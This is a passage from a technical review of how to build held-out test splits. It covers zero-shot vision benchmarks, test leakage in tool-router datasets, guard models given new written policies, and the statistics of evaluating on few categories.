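All ten methods did worse on the corrected animal split, by between 9 and 20 points. The two benchmarks with little overlap barely changed, as expected if exposure caused the drop. But aPY had about as much overlap as the animals, and eight of the ten methods did better on its corrected split. Correcting a split means testing on different classes, which may be easier or harder for other reasons. The aPY test set also tripled, from 2,644 to 7,924 images. The 16-point drop on the animals therefore can't be attributed to exposure alone, since some of it could come from harder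 test animals or from a training set that was 18% smaller.

Xian and colleagues found more direct evidence within the old splits, where every method was more accurate on the overlapping test classes than on the others. This comparison also has a weakness, because the classes in ImageNet may be easier to recognise anyway. Together, the two comparisons make it likely that exposure raised the old scores, but they don't show by how much.

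The correction also changed the ranking of the methods. In the extended version of the study, also called *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), a method named SAE ranked first of 13 on the old animal split, with 80.6% accuracy, but ninth on the corrected split, with 53.0%. *A Generative Model For Zero Shot Learning Using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2017) reports 85.8% on the old animal split, but calls its high scores on such splits inconclusive and adopts the corrected ones.

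A corrected split is only valid for the pretraining data its makers checked. In one published result, a method reached 62.8% accuracy on SUN with a network pretrained on MIT Places, a collection of scene photographs that shares classes with both the training and test sets of SUN. The same method scored 59.1% on the same split with ImageNet features. Places features probably suit scene photographs better anyway, so exposure to the test classes may explain only part of the difference.

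Comparing class names can also miss an overlap. Many programs that recognise actions in video use networks pretrained on a collection called Kinetics. An earlier list of test actions thought to have no counterpart in Kinetics included "typing" and "writing on board". *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (2021) disputes that list and removes test classes that resemble a pretraining class in meaning or appearance.

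### Choosing among seen and unseen classes

In these tests, every photograph showed one of the ten unseen animals, and the program chose only among those ten. A program in use would not have its choices narrowed this way, so Xian and colleagues also ran a generalised test, with new photographs of both seen and unseen animals and all 50 names as possible answers.

| Method | Unseen animals, 10 possible answers | Unseen animals, 50 possible answers | Seen animals, 50 possible answers | Harmonic mean of the last two |
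|---|---|---|---|---|
| SJE | 65.6% | 11.3% | 74.6% | 19.6% |
| ALE | 59.9% | 16.8% | 76.1% | 27.5% |
| SYNC | 54.0% | 8.9% | 87.3% | 16.2% |
| Direct attribute prediction | 44.1% | 0.0% | 88.7% | 0.0% |

Direct attribute prediction labelled every photograph of an unseen animal as a seen one. An ordinary average of its accuracy on seen and unseen animals would be 44%, which hides this failure. The harmonic mean of the two scores, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), is high only when both scores are high.

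ALE and SJE show why seen classes have an advantage. They score how well an image fits a description with the function

*F*(*x*, *y*) = *θ*(*x*)ᵀ *W* *φ*(*y*),

where *θ*(*x*) is the list of image features, *φ*(*y*) is the list of attributes for class *y*, and *W* is a table of weights. Training adjusts *W* until photographs of cows score higher for "cow" than for any other training class. It never requires a photograph of a hippopotamus to score higher for "hippopotamus" than for "cow". When the seen names are possible answers, many of them therefore outscore the correct one.

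Adding a step that first decides whether a photograph shows a new class can reduce the problem but not eliminate it. In a method called CMT, this step raised accuracy on unseen animals from 0.9% to 8.4% and lowered accuracy on seen animals by less than a percentage point.

### What "unseen" means after web-scale pretraining

A researcher can compare ten test animals with a list of 1,000 ImageNet classes by hand. That is impractical for models such as CLIP, which learn to match images with captions collected from the web. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) examines CLIP models pretrained on four collections of between 3 million and 400 million captioned images. It estimates how often each test concept appeared in the pretraining data and compares that frequency with the models' "zero-shot" accuracy. The two are closely related, and the paper concludes that steady gains in accuracy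 on a concept require exponentially more examples of it.

One of its 17 classification benchmarks is CUB, the bird collection that Xian and colleagues had corrected. "Zero-shot" therefore means something weaker for CLIP than it did in 2009. CLIP has not been trained on the benchmark's labelled images, but it may have been trained on thousands of captioned photographs of the same birds. If so, the benchmark measures how well the model uses what it learned from the web, which is useful to know but does not test recognition of a new category.

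Researchers can still withhold a category from one stage of training. Many vision-language models join a pretrained image network to a pretrained language model with a small projection layer, which converts image features into inputs for the language model. *Prompt the Unseen* (2025) withheld some object labels from the training of that layer alone. On multiple-choice questions about images from the Visual Genome collection, accuracy was 84.2% for labels used in training and 74.2% for withheld ones. For withheld labels in images from another collection, OpenImages, it was 68.7%. The 10-point gap on Visual Genome reflects only what was withheld from the projection layer, since both pretrained parts may have had extensive exposure to the withheld objects.

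Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, report that a combined model can fail to recognise a concept that both of its parts know, if the concept is missing from the paired images and text used to join them. They offer a mathematical explanation. Let *v* be the image vector for a concept, *w* its text vector, and *T* a linear projection that converts one into the other. Suppose that the image vectors satisfy

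*v*(zebra) = *v*(horse) + *v*(stripes).

If *T* is correct for horses and stripes, it must send the zebra vector to *w*(horse) + *w*(stripes), because it is linear. This is correct only if *w*(zebra) equals that sum. More generally, a linear projection can be correct for every concept only if each such equation among the image vectors also holds among the text vectors.

To test whether image and text vectors share these relationships, Gideoni and colleagues used 15,455 analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". Text models placed the right answer in their top ten more than 75% of the time, while image models did so less than 45% of the time. Some of that difference arises because many of the analogies involve countries or cities, which are hard to show in a picture. *Prompt the Unseen* found much better transfer to missing concepts, perhaps because partial information about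 an object is often enough to rule out the wrong options in a multiple-choice question.

Given these results, researchers need to state which part of a model was exposed to a category, and in what form. Exposure to images of zebras and to written descriptions of them may not be enough if no training example connected the two.

### Test questions in a shared training pool

Exposure can also come from the labelled data that researchers use to train or supply a system. Chakraborty and colleagues found a clear case while building STUN-Bench, a test for tool routers. A tool router is a program that picks a tool, such as an online weather service, for each user request. It retrieves five candidate tools by comparing the request with stored text, and then a language model chooses one.

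Researchers train many routers on ToolBench, a public pool of 196,023 requests labelled with the tools that can answer them. They often evaluate these routers on StableToolBench, which has 729 test requests after some cleaning. Two of its test groups cover single tools labelled "unseen" in ToolBench, 172 tools in total.

All 729 test requests were in the training pool, word for word. A simple classifier trained on weighted word counts from the pool therefore scored 100%. Chakraborty and colleagues removed 1,916 exact or close copies of the test requests and retrained the classifier on 25,000 of the remaining items. It still scored 81.7%, while the best router that used a language model scored 58.7%.

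The classifier did so well because the pool contained other labelled requests for all 172 "unseen" tools. A language model had written each request from a tool's description, so requests for the same tool share distinctive words. Removing copies of the test questions left these other requests in the pool.

The problem can spread to other datasets. ToolRet-train, a later collection for training retrieval models, contains 532 of the 729 test requests word for word. Chakraborty and colleagues also checked 16 published methods that learn from ToolBench data. In two cases the researchers reported excluding the test requests, and in another two they reported excluding the unseen tools. The others may have excluded them without reporting it, so the survey does not show how many published scores are too high.

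### Removal by label and by mention

STUN-Bench uses two rules to withhold the 172 tools. The label rule deletes every item that lists one of them as a correct answer. The mention rule deletes items that name one of them anywhere else, such as in the request or the information attached to it. Suppose a service called CityAir is withheld. The label rule deletes "How bad is the smog in Delhi?" if its label is CityAir. The mention rule deletes a request labelled with a weather service if the attached information also names CityAir.

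The label rule deleted 20,289 items and the mention rule another 83,114, leaving 90,704. Deleting by name is easier here than for malware families, which often have several names, because the catalogue gives each tool one identifier. The rules control only the shared pool and the training of the researchers' own retriever, so the language models in the router may still have been exposed to the same tools in pretraining.

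Chakraborty and colleagues applied the rules separately to find out which one mattered. For each version of the pool, they gave the router the tool descriptions and past requests drawn from that pool. They then took the 309 test requests that only withheld tools could answer and measured recall, the share of requests for which a correct tool was among the five candidates.

| Stored text available to the router | Recall on withheld tools |
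|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 0.689 |
| Descriptions and past requests, mention rule only | 0.775 |
| Descriptions and past requests, label rule only | 0.321 |
| Descriptions and past requests, both rules | 0.333 |

When only the mention rule was applied, the pool still held labelled requests for the tools under test, and past requests appeared to help with "new" tools. The label rule reversed that result, and adding the mention rule as well changed recall by only about a point. An evaluator could delete more than 80,000 items by name and still get a badly misleading score. As written, the mention rule also covers names in the list of correct answers, so it would remove most of the labelled items. The version that used only this rule presumably left those items in, since otherwise recall should have been close to 0.333.

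Two people checked 50 of the benchmark's 309 requests and found one with a wrong answer and 23 with incomplete answers, usually because the listed tool could do only part of what the user wanted or another tool was at least as suitable.

### How much exposure raises a retriever's score

In the previous experiment, the router could search past requests as stored text. To measure the effect of exposure during training, Chakraborty and colleagues trained the retrieval model BGE-base separately on two sets of 87,599 items each. One set contained no labels or mentions of the withheld tools, and the other was a random sample that still included them. Neither contained copies or close paraphrases of the test requests. Both models received the same number of training updates, 1,051.

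Using only tool descriptions at test time, the model without exposure had a recall of 0.873 on the withheld tools, and the model with exposure had 0.929. The difference is 5.6 points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.2). On a separate collection of tools unrelated to ToolBench, the two models scored 0.219 and 0.224. Exposure therefore made the model better at finding these particular tools without making it noticeably better at finding tools in general.

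A third model, whose training set also included 353 exact copies of test requests, had a recall of 0.934, which is within statistical error of 0.929. Nearly all of the inflation therefore came from other requests that labelled or named the same tools, which a check for copied test questions would have missed.

The effect was much larger when the researchers retrained ToolBench's own retriever. The table shows its recall on the two groups of supposedly unseen tools.

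| Training data | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Released training set | 0.696 | 0.777 |
| Items for the withheld tools removed | 0.330 | 0.307 |
| Random sample of about the same reduced size | 0.705 | 0.827 |

The last row shows that having less data did not cause the drop. Recall on a third group, which uses familiar tools, did not fall. The effect is probably larger partly because this retriever starts from BERT, a general language model, whereas BGE-base could already match questions with relevant text before the extra training.

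These retrained versions did considerably worse than the retriever that ToolBench's developers released, which scores above 0.95 on both groups, so the experiment cannot correct the published scores. The released retriever's recall was 0.974 on the tools withheld in STUN-Bench, which had been in its training data, but only 0.005 on the unrelated collection, where guessing would give about 0.001. That collection is hard for every retriever, but the BGE model trained without exposure reached 0.219. Chakraborty and colleagues could not determine whether the released retriever did badly there because it had memorised its training tools or because the data was of an unfamiliar kind.

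### Crowding by past requests

Developers who share past requests between organisations hope that a router will learn from other organisations' experience. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this with simulated requests from five organisations, using the general-purpose retriever Jina-v2 and the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the share of requests for which the router chose a correct tool.

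| Stored text | Leaky pool, all test requests | STUN-Bench, all test requests | STUN-Bench, withheld tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.534 |
| Descriptions and past requests | 0.587 | 0.422 | 0.278 |

The leaky pool no longer had close copies of the test requests, but it still had labels for every tool. Sharing experience improved accuracy by 6 points on that pool, but on STUN-Bench it reduced accuracy by 11 points overall and by about 26 on the withheld tools. Someone who tested only on the leaky pool would have recommended a method that makes new tools much harder to find.

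The benefit on the leaky pool was also fragile. With a stricter paraphrase filter, accuracy with past requests fell to 0.480, below the score for descriptions alone, although the researchers ran this version only once. A simpler way of combining the organisations' requests scored 0.532 over three runs, about the same as descriptions alone. Much of the apparent benefit came from past requests that closely resembled the test examples.

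The fall from 0.534 to 0.278 has a different cause from the failures of classifiers that memorise trigger patterns. Only the stored text changed between the two tests, and neither the retriever nor the language model was trained further. Past requests look more like a new request than a tool description does, so they tend to get higher similarity scores. If a user asks about smog in Delhi, dozens of old questions about the weather in Indian cities may rank above the description of a new air-quality service. The service then drops out of the five candidates and the language model cannot choose it, a problem Chakraborty and colleagues call crowding.

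The number of stored requests also matters, because the router ranks each tool by its best-matching entry. Suppose that an entry for a wrong tool outscores the right description with probability *ε*, and that each wrong tool has *k* independent entries. The chance that a given wrong tool ranks higher is

1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵏ.

With 1,000 wrong tools and *ε* = 0.002, if each wrong tool has one entry, about two rank above the right one, so the right one is usually among the five candidates. If each wrong tool has ten entries, about 20 rank above the right one, so it usually isn't among the five.

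Several measurements support this explanation. Recall on the withheld tools fell from 0.689 with no past requests to 0.493 with past requests from one organisation and 0.333 with past requests from all five. For 78% of the requests, a past request for another tool scored higher than the correct tool's description. When the researchers ranked tools by the average score of their entries instead of the highest, the loss of accuracy shrank from about 25 points to 11, but past requests then gave no benefit on familiar tools.

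The loss had little to do with how the language model processed the candidates. Accuracy on withheld tools changed by about 24 points when a different stored text supplied the candidates, but by less than one point when the router presented them to the language model differently.

Crowding can also be remedied without retraining. The researchers kept descriptions and past requests in separate lists, and reserved three of the five places for tools found by description. Accuracy on the withheld tools recovered to 0.520, and accuracy on all requests was 0.539, slightly above the 0.528 for descriptions alone. If the router had failed because it had memorised triggers, changing how it filled the five places would probably not have restored most of its accuracy.

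The size of the loss depends on the retriever and the data. Four general-purpose retrievers lost 26 to 35 points of recall on the withheld tools in STUN-Bench, but 1.5 to 8 points on the unrelated collection, where recall was already low. In the main experiment, a language model wrote all the requests from tool descriptions, and real users' requests may cause more or less crowding.

Retrievers trained to match requests with tool descriptions lost less. In STUN-Bench, the BGE model trained without exposure to the withheld tools lost 7.1 points of recall, and its drop in final accuracy, from 0.687 to 0.665, was within statistical error. A similar model trained on the full ToolBench pool, including the withheld tools, lost 4.2 points of recall. Seeing those tools in training had made it better at finding them, which partly hid how much harder the past requests would make it to find a tool it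 had never seen.

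## Written rules and policies that arrive only at test time

The tool routers in the previous section received a written description of each new tool. A model can also receive a written rule with each input and have to apply it, unlike a classifier that never receives the rules used to label its training data. For example, a content filter might receive a photograph together with a company's policy on weapons. The company can change its policy without retraining the filter, as long as the filter applies the policy it is given instead of repeating answers it learned for older ones. Testing the filter on rules absent from training can check this, but only if those rules often require different answers from the old ones.

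### Two rules for one input

Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Which Differences Matter?*, built such a test from arithmetic. Each rule combines three whole numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, using addition, subtraction, multiplication, minimum or maximum. Some questions state a rule and ask whether the result is greater than 0. Others ask the model to rate the result on a scale, or to pick the record with the lowest or highest result.

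Some of the questions come in groups of four, which apply two rules to the same two inputs:

| Rule | *x* = 0, *y* = −8, *z* = 0 | *x* = 0, *y* = 6, *z* = −10 |
|---|---|---|
| (*x* × *y*) + max(*y*, *z*) | 0, so "no" | 6, so "yes" |
| (*x* × *y*) − (*y* − *z*) | 8, so "yes" | −16, so "no" |

Changing either the rule or the input reverses the answer. A model that ignores the rule gives the same answer to both questions in a column, so it gets at most one of them right, and at most two of the four overall. A model that ignores the numbers has the same limit because it gives the same answer to both questions in a row.

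To show this, Lai and colleagues wrote a program that gives each input its most common answer under the training rules, whatever rule the question states. The program answered 40.3% of these questions correctly, while a language model without extra training answered 33.8% correctly. But the program completed none of the groups, whereas random guessing would complete 2.8% of them.

### Reserved arithmetic rules

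Two rules can have different formulas and still give the same answers. Lai and colleagues therefore calculated the result of every rule on all 15,625 possible inputs and grouped the rules that gave the same answers. They reserved 26 of these groups, arranged in 13 pairs, for the final test. For each pair and each of ten versions of the tasks, they drew 16 new inputs and asked about each input under both rules, which gives 13 × 10 × 16 × 2 = 4,160 questions.

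They applied two training methods to Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, using sets of eight other rules. One used LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable weights throughout the model. The other left the model unchanged and trained a small network on its activations. They finished all training before generating any questions about the reserved rules.

| Model | Correct: trained rules, new inputs | Correct: reserved rules | All four correct: trained rules | All four correct: reserved rules |
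|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 36.3% | 38.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Small network on activations | 45.7% | 42.5% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| LoRA | 75.4% | 57.1% | 35.9% | 9.6% |

Guessing would get about 33% of the individual questions right. LoRA learned something that carried over to the reserved rules, but its accuracy on them was about 18 points lower than on the trained rules. Its score for completing groups of four fell by nearly three-quarters. That larger drop probably isn't a separate problem, because small losses on single questions add up when all four answers must be correct. In an earlier test on other new rules, LoRA completed 13.2% of the groups, close to the 12.2% that Lai and colleagues got by shuffling its answers between groups.

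The study trained models on two different sets of eight rules, labelled A and B here. To find out how much LoRA relied on these training rules, the study matched each reserved rule with the training rule that agreed with it most often, then separated the questions on which the two rules agreed from those on which they disagreed.

| Training rules | Nearest training rule | Accuracy before LoRA | Accuracy after LoRA |
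|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | Agrees | 40.8% | 70.9% |
| Set A | Disagrees | 34.5% | 32.1% |
| Set B | Agrees | 42.5% | 70.7% |
| Set B | Disagrees | 31.1% | 43.7% |

Training on set A raised accuracy only where the old rule gave the right answer. Training on set B also raised it by 12.6 points where the old rule was wrong, so those models must have learned more than the old answers. An evaluator who tried only one set of training rules could have reached either conclusion, depending on which one they used.

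Lai and colleagues also rewrote all the rules in a different notation without changing their meaning. For example, min(*x*, *y*) − (*y* + *z*) became "difference(minimum(*x*, *y*), sum(*y*, *z*))". With the rewritten rules, LoRA's accuracy at picking the record with the highest result fell from 50.7% to 42.0%.

A model can also read a new rule correctly and then get the arithmetic wrong. Lai and colleagues checked for this with Jev, the commercial model that Kisielewicz and colleagues had tested on web attacks. They added a table with the result of every rule for every record, so that Jev only had to find the right row. Its accuracy rose from 54.4% to 90.6%, and the share of groups of four it completed rose from 20.3% to 75.7%. Most of its errors had therefore come from the calculation.

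They then attached the rows to the wrong rules. This changed the implied answer to 191 questions that Jev had got right with the correct table, and Jev switched to the new answer on 169 of them. Jev was evidently looking up the rule named in the question. The LoRA models gained only 3.5 points from the correct table and switched in 17 of 90 cases.

All the reserved rules are new combinations of the five operations used in the training rules, and they have the same structure. The language model's pretraining data almost certainly included arithmetic of this kind.

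### Related rules in training

To avoid pretraining exposure, Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, trained a small network from scratch to solve puzzles on a 6 × 6 grid. As in Sudoku, every row and column must contain each number from 1 to 6 once. Each "world" adds two to four rules from a pool of 49. For example, one rule requires each number in row 6 to be 3 more than the number in the same column of row 1, wrapping from 6 back to 1.

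One version of the network received a description of each added rule, listing its type, axis, position and parameter. The example above would be written "link, row, 1 and 6, 3". Another version received two solved puzzles from the same world and had to infer the rules from them, and a third received only the puzzle.

The version without rule information is the baseline for the other scores. The numbers already in a puzzle give some clues to its rules, and this version solved 60.5% of new puzzles from familiar worlds. A network that received a description and scored 60% would have shown no sign of using it. Gangloff and Hůla measured the baseline separately for each test because some worlds are easier than others.

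| What is new in the test | Description | Two solved puzzles | No rule information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the puzzle | 99.2% | 95.2% | 60.5% |
| The combination of rules | 98.5% | 95.4% | 65.4% |
| Rules from two groups that never appeared together | 67.6% | 82.3% | 63.1% |
| A rule, with no related rules in training | 34.6% | 65.0% | 52.1% |

The network given descriptions handled new combinations almost perfectly, but scored only a few points above the floor when the test combined rules from two groups that had been kept separate in training. On new rules it scored 17.5 points below the floor, so the descriptions made its performance worse.

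The new rules in the last row linked two columns. The training data contained links between rows and other rules about columns, but no links between columns. Gangloff and Hůla then added such links to some of the 500 training worlds, but kept the five test rules out and left the test puzzles unchanged.

| Training worlds with a related rule | Description: new rules | Two solved puzzles: new rules | No rule information: new rules | Description: new combinations |
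|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.6% | 65.0% | 52.1% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 48.5% | 70.0% | 52.5% | 98.5% |
| 25 | 48.0% | 77.0% | 53.2% | 98.4% |
| 100 | 79.0% | 86.6% | 57.7% | 98.2% |
| 228 | 79.0% | 90.8% | 56.7% | 97.8% |

Accuracy on new combinations of trained rules, shown in the last column, barely changes. A developer who tested only those combinations could not have told the network that scored 34.6% on new rules from the one that scored 79.0%. The exact shape of the rise in accuracy on new rules is uncertain, because with 25 related worlds a second set of training worlds gave 69.2% instead of 48.0%.

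Gangloff and Hůla suggest that the network becomes dependent on the description. This would happen because, if every training puzzle comes with a correct description, the network never has to infer a rule from the grid, so it has no other way to find the rule when the description is unfamiliar. To test this, they blanked out the description for half of the training examples. With no related rules in training, the score on new rules rose from 34.6% to 58.8%, above the floor, and the score on new combinations fell by about two points. This supports their explanation, although they did not examine what the network represents internally.

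### Photographs whose verdict depends on the policy

A photograph of a boxing match may be fine on social media but not on a school website. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from such cases, with 265 images and 2,000 image-policy combinations. Each prompt contains seven policies, one for each type of risk, and the correct verdict is "block" if any of them forbids the image. Nearly every image is allowed in some prompts and blocked in others.

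Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon or a combat sport, and the majority answer became an attribute. A program then applied each policy to the attributes to label each image. Human reviewers who judged the images without knowing these labels were 88% to 90% accurate.

The benchmark has 28 policies. Song and colleagues trained their guard on 16 of them, using different images, so only 12 are absent from its training data. The training data also includes 14 policies that are not in the benchmark.

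Besides F1, Song and colleagues report a policy-flip score, which uses the same idea as the paired arithmetic questions. They take two prompts with the same image and type of risk but opposite correct verdicts, and count the pair as correct only if the model gets both right. They average the results over the images and types of risk. The table also gives scores for a program that blocks every image, calculated from the equal numbers of "block" and "allow" labels.

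| Model | F1: trained policies | F1: held-out policies | Policy flips: trained policies | Policy flips: held-out policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.8 | 67.0 | 73.8 | 70.4 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 85.6 | 47.8 | 79.0 | 50.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.0 | 74.2 | 45.4 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 61.7 | 37.1 | 32.1 | 22.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 63.6 | 54.7 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Block everything | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

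The two PolicyShiftGuard models had similar F1 scores on the trained policies but were 19 points apart on the held-out ones. The larger model's held-out F1 of 67.0 looks no better than blocking everything, but the model got both verdicts right in about 70% of the cases where the correct verdict changed with the policy. GuardReasoner had a respectable F1 but almost never changed its verdict correctly when the policy changed.

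The drop in F1 may not come entirely from the new policies. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which Song and colleagues did not train, lost almost 25 points, while Gemini gained 7. The two parts of the benchmark also contain different material. Nudity is the main subject of 386 of the 1,000 prompts with trained policies and 66 of the 1,000 with held-out policies.

The held-out policies use the same image attributes as the training policies, so they are new mainly in how they combine familiar conditions. For example, a held-out policy for news archives blocks toy weapons and fictional gore, as the school policy in the training data does, but it differs in what it allows.

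Matched pairs were also useful in training. In its last stage, the guard trained on pairs of prompts that placed the same image under two policies, one that blocked it and one that allowed it. The guard was penalised unless it gave the image a clearly higher "unsafe" score under the blocking policy. For the larger model, this raised the policy-flip score on held-out policies from 57.5 to 70.4 but lowered it on trained policies from 83.1 to 73.8. Without the penalty, the same stage reduced the average F1 from 72.9 to 59.2, so extra policies alone did not help.

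### Old subjects with new category boundaries

Another way to obtain new policies is to divide the same subject differently. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Shieldstral* a classifier that receives content and a question such as "Does this content promote violence?" and returns a score for "yes". They trained it with a list of 73 narrow categories and tested it with a separately designed list of 52. For example, the training list has "Guns and Illegal Weapons" and "Indiscriminate Weapons", while the test list has "Conventional Weapons" and "WMDs".

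Each test question comes with texts about two neighbouring categories. For a question about deliberate physical harm, one text describes an assault and the other a kidnapping. Both texts are harmful, so a classifier that only detects harm in general will get one of them wrong.

Shieldstral scored an F1 of 91.3% on this test, compared with 94.1% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a much larger model that reasons before it answers. No narrow test category exactly matches a single training category, so Shieldstral could not have succeeded by remembering category names. However, the subjects were familiar from training. Calvi and colleagues count ten of the twelve broad test classes as having a counterpart in training. Their own comparison of the lists shows counterparts for all twelve, because one broad training class on crime includes the material that the test list divides into property crime, cybercrime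 and drug crime.

They also measured what each stage of training added, using a validation set written by the same language models as the training data. Training on public datasets gave an F1 of 61.1%, and adding texts generated for the 73 categories raised it to 84.4%. The 61.1% is a weak score for this set, though Calvi and colleagues take it as evidence of generalisation to unseen policies. The original model answered "no" to everything and was 37.8% accurate, so 62.2% of the correct answers are "yes", and a program that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of about 77%. The classifier trained on public data had still learned something useful, because 90.8% of its "yes" answers were correct, but it missed more than half of the violations.

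### New scenarios with the same policy templates

In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a guard that checks an AI agent's actions against a written policy before they run. They wrote the policies from templates in ten families, such as spending limits, forbidden hours and access to other people's records. The template "Each [operation] must not exceed [limit]" might become "Each transfer must not exceed $500". Every violation in the test uses a tool that the policy permits, so the guard cannot succeed by learning a list of banned tools.

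None of the test scenarios appeared in training. Shang and colleagues call some of them "out-of-domain" because training included no scenarios from the same groups. They also tested the guard on VIOLA and PolicyGuardBench, two benchmarks built by other researchers. The table gives the share of cases with a violation that the guard let through, and the share of harmless cases in which it blocked something.

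| Test | Violations let through: before training | After training | Harmless cases blocked: before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scenarios, familiar groups | 19.6% | 8.2% | 3.6% | 7.5% |
| New scenarios, new groups | 17.1% | 7.9% | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| VIOLA | 27.1% | 18.8% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| PolicyGuardBench | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.0% | 8.6% |

The trained guard did about equally well on familiar and new groups of scenarios. This is weak evidence that it can apply new kinds of policy, because both tests use the same ten families and the same templates as the training data. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot draw that conclusion because the templates and environment are shared.

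The gains were smaller on the other benchmarks, which better test how the guard handles unfamiliar policies. On VIOLA, the guard let fewer violations through but blocked something in two-thirds of the harmless cases. There were only 18 harmless cases, and the researchers had used the test set while adapting the guard to the benchmark's format. On PolicyGuardBench, training did not change the share of missed violations.

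## How to build the split and what a gap shows

The researchers in the previous sections withheld different things, and their test examples always had something in common with the training data.

| What the researchers withheld | What the test examples still shared with training |
|---|---|
| Words | Neighbouring words that mark any category word, such as "other" and "such" |
| Labelling rules | Remaining rules for similar cases |
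| Malware and attack families | Copied code, other names for the same family, the software that ran the attacks |
| Datasets of malicious prompts | Similar attacks from other collections |
| Written policies | The same conditions or templates in new combinations |

Some overlap is unavoidable, because nobody could classify an example that had nothing in common with the training data. The evaluator has to decide which kinds of overlap will also exist when the classifier is in use, and remove the others.

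### A procedure

Suppose a company has trained a detector on twelve kinds of fraudulent email, including fake invoices. The company wants to know how the detector will handle a kind of fraud that nobody has collected examples of yet.

1. Write down the claim that the test should support. Here it might be that the detector will catch at least 70% of a new kind of fraud while flagging at most 1% of genuine email. A claim about new senders would need a different split.
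2. Choose a unit to withhold that is large enough to include everything the detector could recognise without having learned to spot fraud. In one collection of drone radio signals, two receivers recorded the lower and upper halves of the same band during each flight. Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, therefore treated the two files as a single unit.
3. Remove related examples, whatever their label. Some emails labelled "password theft" may also contain a fake invoice. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, faced this problem with programs that reconstruct what a person is looking at from a brain scan. To withhold animals, they removed every picture whose annotations listed one. Grouping the pictures by overall similarity would have left in those with an animal in the background. The evaluator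 should also search prompts and retrieved text for mentions of the category, and report any exposure that remains.
4. Withhold the matching negatives, as King and colleagues did with harmless sessions from the same hosts as the attacks. Here the matching negatives are genuine invoices. If they stay in training after the fake ones have gone, the detector may learn that invoices are always harmless. Removing both gives a cleaner test of whether signs of fraud carry over from other kinds. Keeping the genuine ones may be more realistic, since most companies already receive them.
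5. Use separate categories for training, validation and testing. With twelve kinds of fraud, the company could train on eight, use two to choose settings and test on two, then repeat the process with different kinds in each role.
6. Fix the threshold before the test. *Passive Reconnaissance of Routing-Layer Defenses in OLSR-Based MANETs using ML* (2026), a study of wireless networks, sets its thresholds on validation data and leaves them unchanged. The evaluator should report the AUC as well, because a high AUC with low recall points to the threshold.
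7. Report every category, with its number of examples, its recall and its score on the random split. An average can hide complete failures, as it did for one of the Android malware detectors.

### Choosing settings without the test categories

Developers usually train many versions of a classifier and keep the best one. If they choose it by its score on the test categories, that score will be too high. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, warns about this leakage. To avoid it, developers can choose a version using new examples from the training categories, or withhold additional categories for validation. Withholding categories looks more like real use, but there is little evidence that it selects better models.

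Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, compared the two options for image classifiers. The split was by source, with domains such as camera locations withheld. On two datasets, Zaveri measured the test accuracy of all 64 candidate settings for each task. The settings chosen by ordinary validation were on average 0.9 points below the best candidate, and those chosen by average score on withheld domains were 2.1 points below it.

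Zaveri then designed a compromise rule that kept the 16 candidates with the best ordinary validation scores and chose the one with the highest mean minus standard deviation across the withheld domains. Zaveri fixed this rule before trying it on two new datasets with 14 test domains. The average gain over ordinary validation was 0.10 points (95% interval −0.69 to 0.96), with better results on five domains and worse results on nine. In all 14 cases, the rule found settings that improved the validation score it was meant to improve, but the improvement mostly did not carry over to the test.

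*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports a similar result for a test closer to a held-out-label split. Selecting models by their scores on ordinary validation data usually gave better models than selecting them by their scores on a withheld combination of attributes. The withheld validation set contained only one combination, so its scores may have been poor predictors of performance on other combinations.

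These results conflict with those of the word-relation researchers, who found that a validation set sharing words with the training set favoured settings that helped the model memorise. Which finding applies may depend on how easily the model can memorise. Developers who cannot spare whole categories for validation can still run a valid test if they don't use the test categories to make any of their choices.

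### Why more examples don't make up for few categories

Suppose that the company withholds six kinds of fraud, with 100 emails of each, and the detector catches 70% of them. If the 600 results were independent, the standard error would be about 0.019. But emails of the same kind tend to succeed or fail together. Let *τ* be the standard deviation of recall between kinds of fraud, and *w* the average variance of a single result within a kind. With *K* kinds and *n* emails of each, the variance of the average recall is

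*τ*²/*K* + *w*/(*Kn*).

Adding more emails of the same kinds shrinks only the second term. If *τ* is 0.2, then *w* is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.2² = 0.17 and the standard error is 0.083, more than four times the first estimate. Collecting 10,000 emails of each kind would lower it only to 0.082, whereas using 24 kinds with 100 emails each would lower it to 0.042.

Statisticians often express this as a design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of examples per category and *ρ* is the share of the total variance that lies between categories. In the example, *ρ* is 0.04/0.21, or about 0.19, and the design effect is about 20. The 600 emails therefore provide about as much information as 30 independent ones.

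*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applied the formula to MMLU-Pro, a test for language models with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The models ranked fourth and fifth were 6.6 points apart. If the questions were independent, 432 would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. But a few subjects accounted for most of the gap. Although *ρ* was only 0.036, the design effect was 31.5 because each subject had about 859 questions. This raised the required number of questions to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

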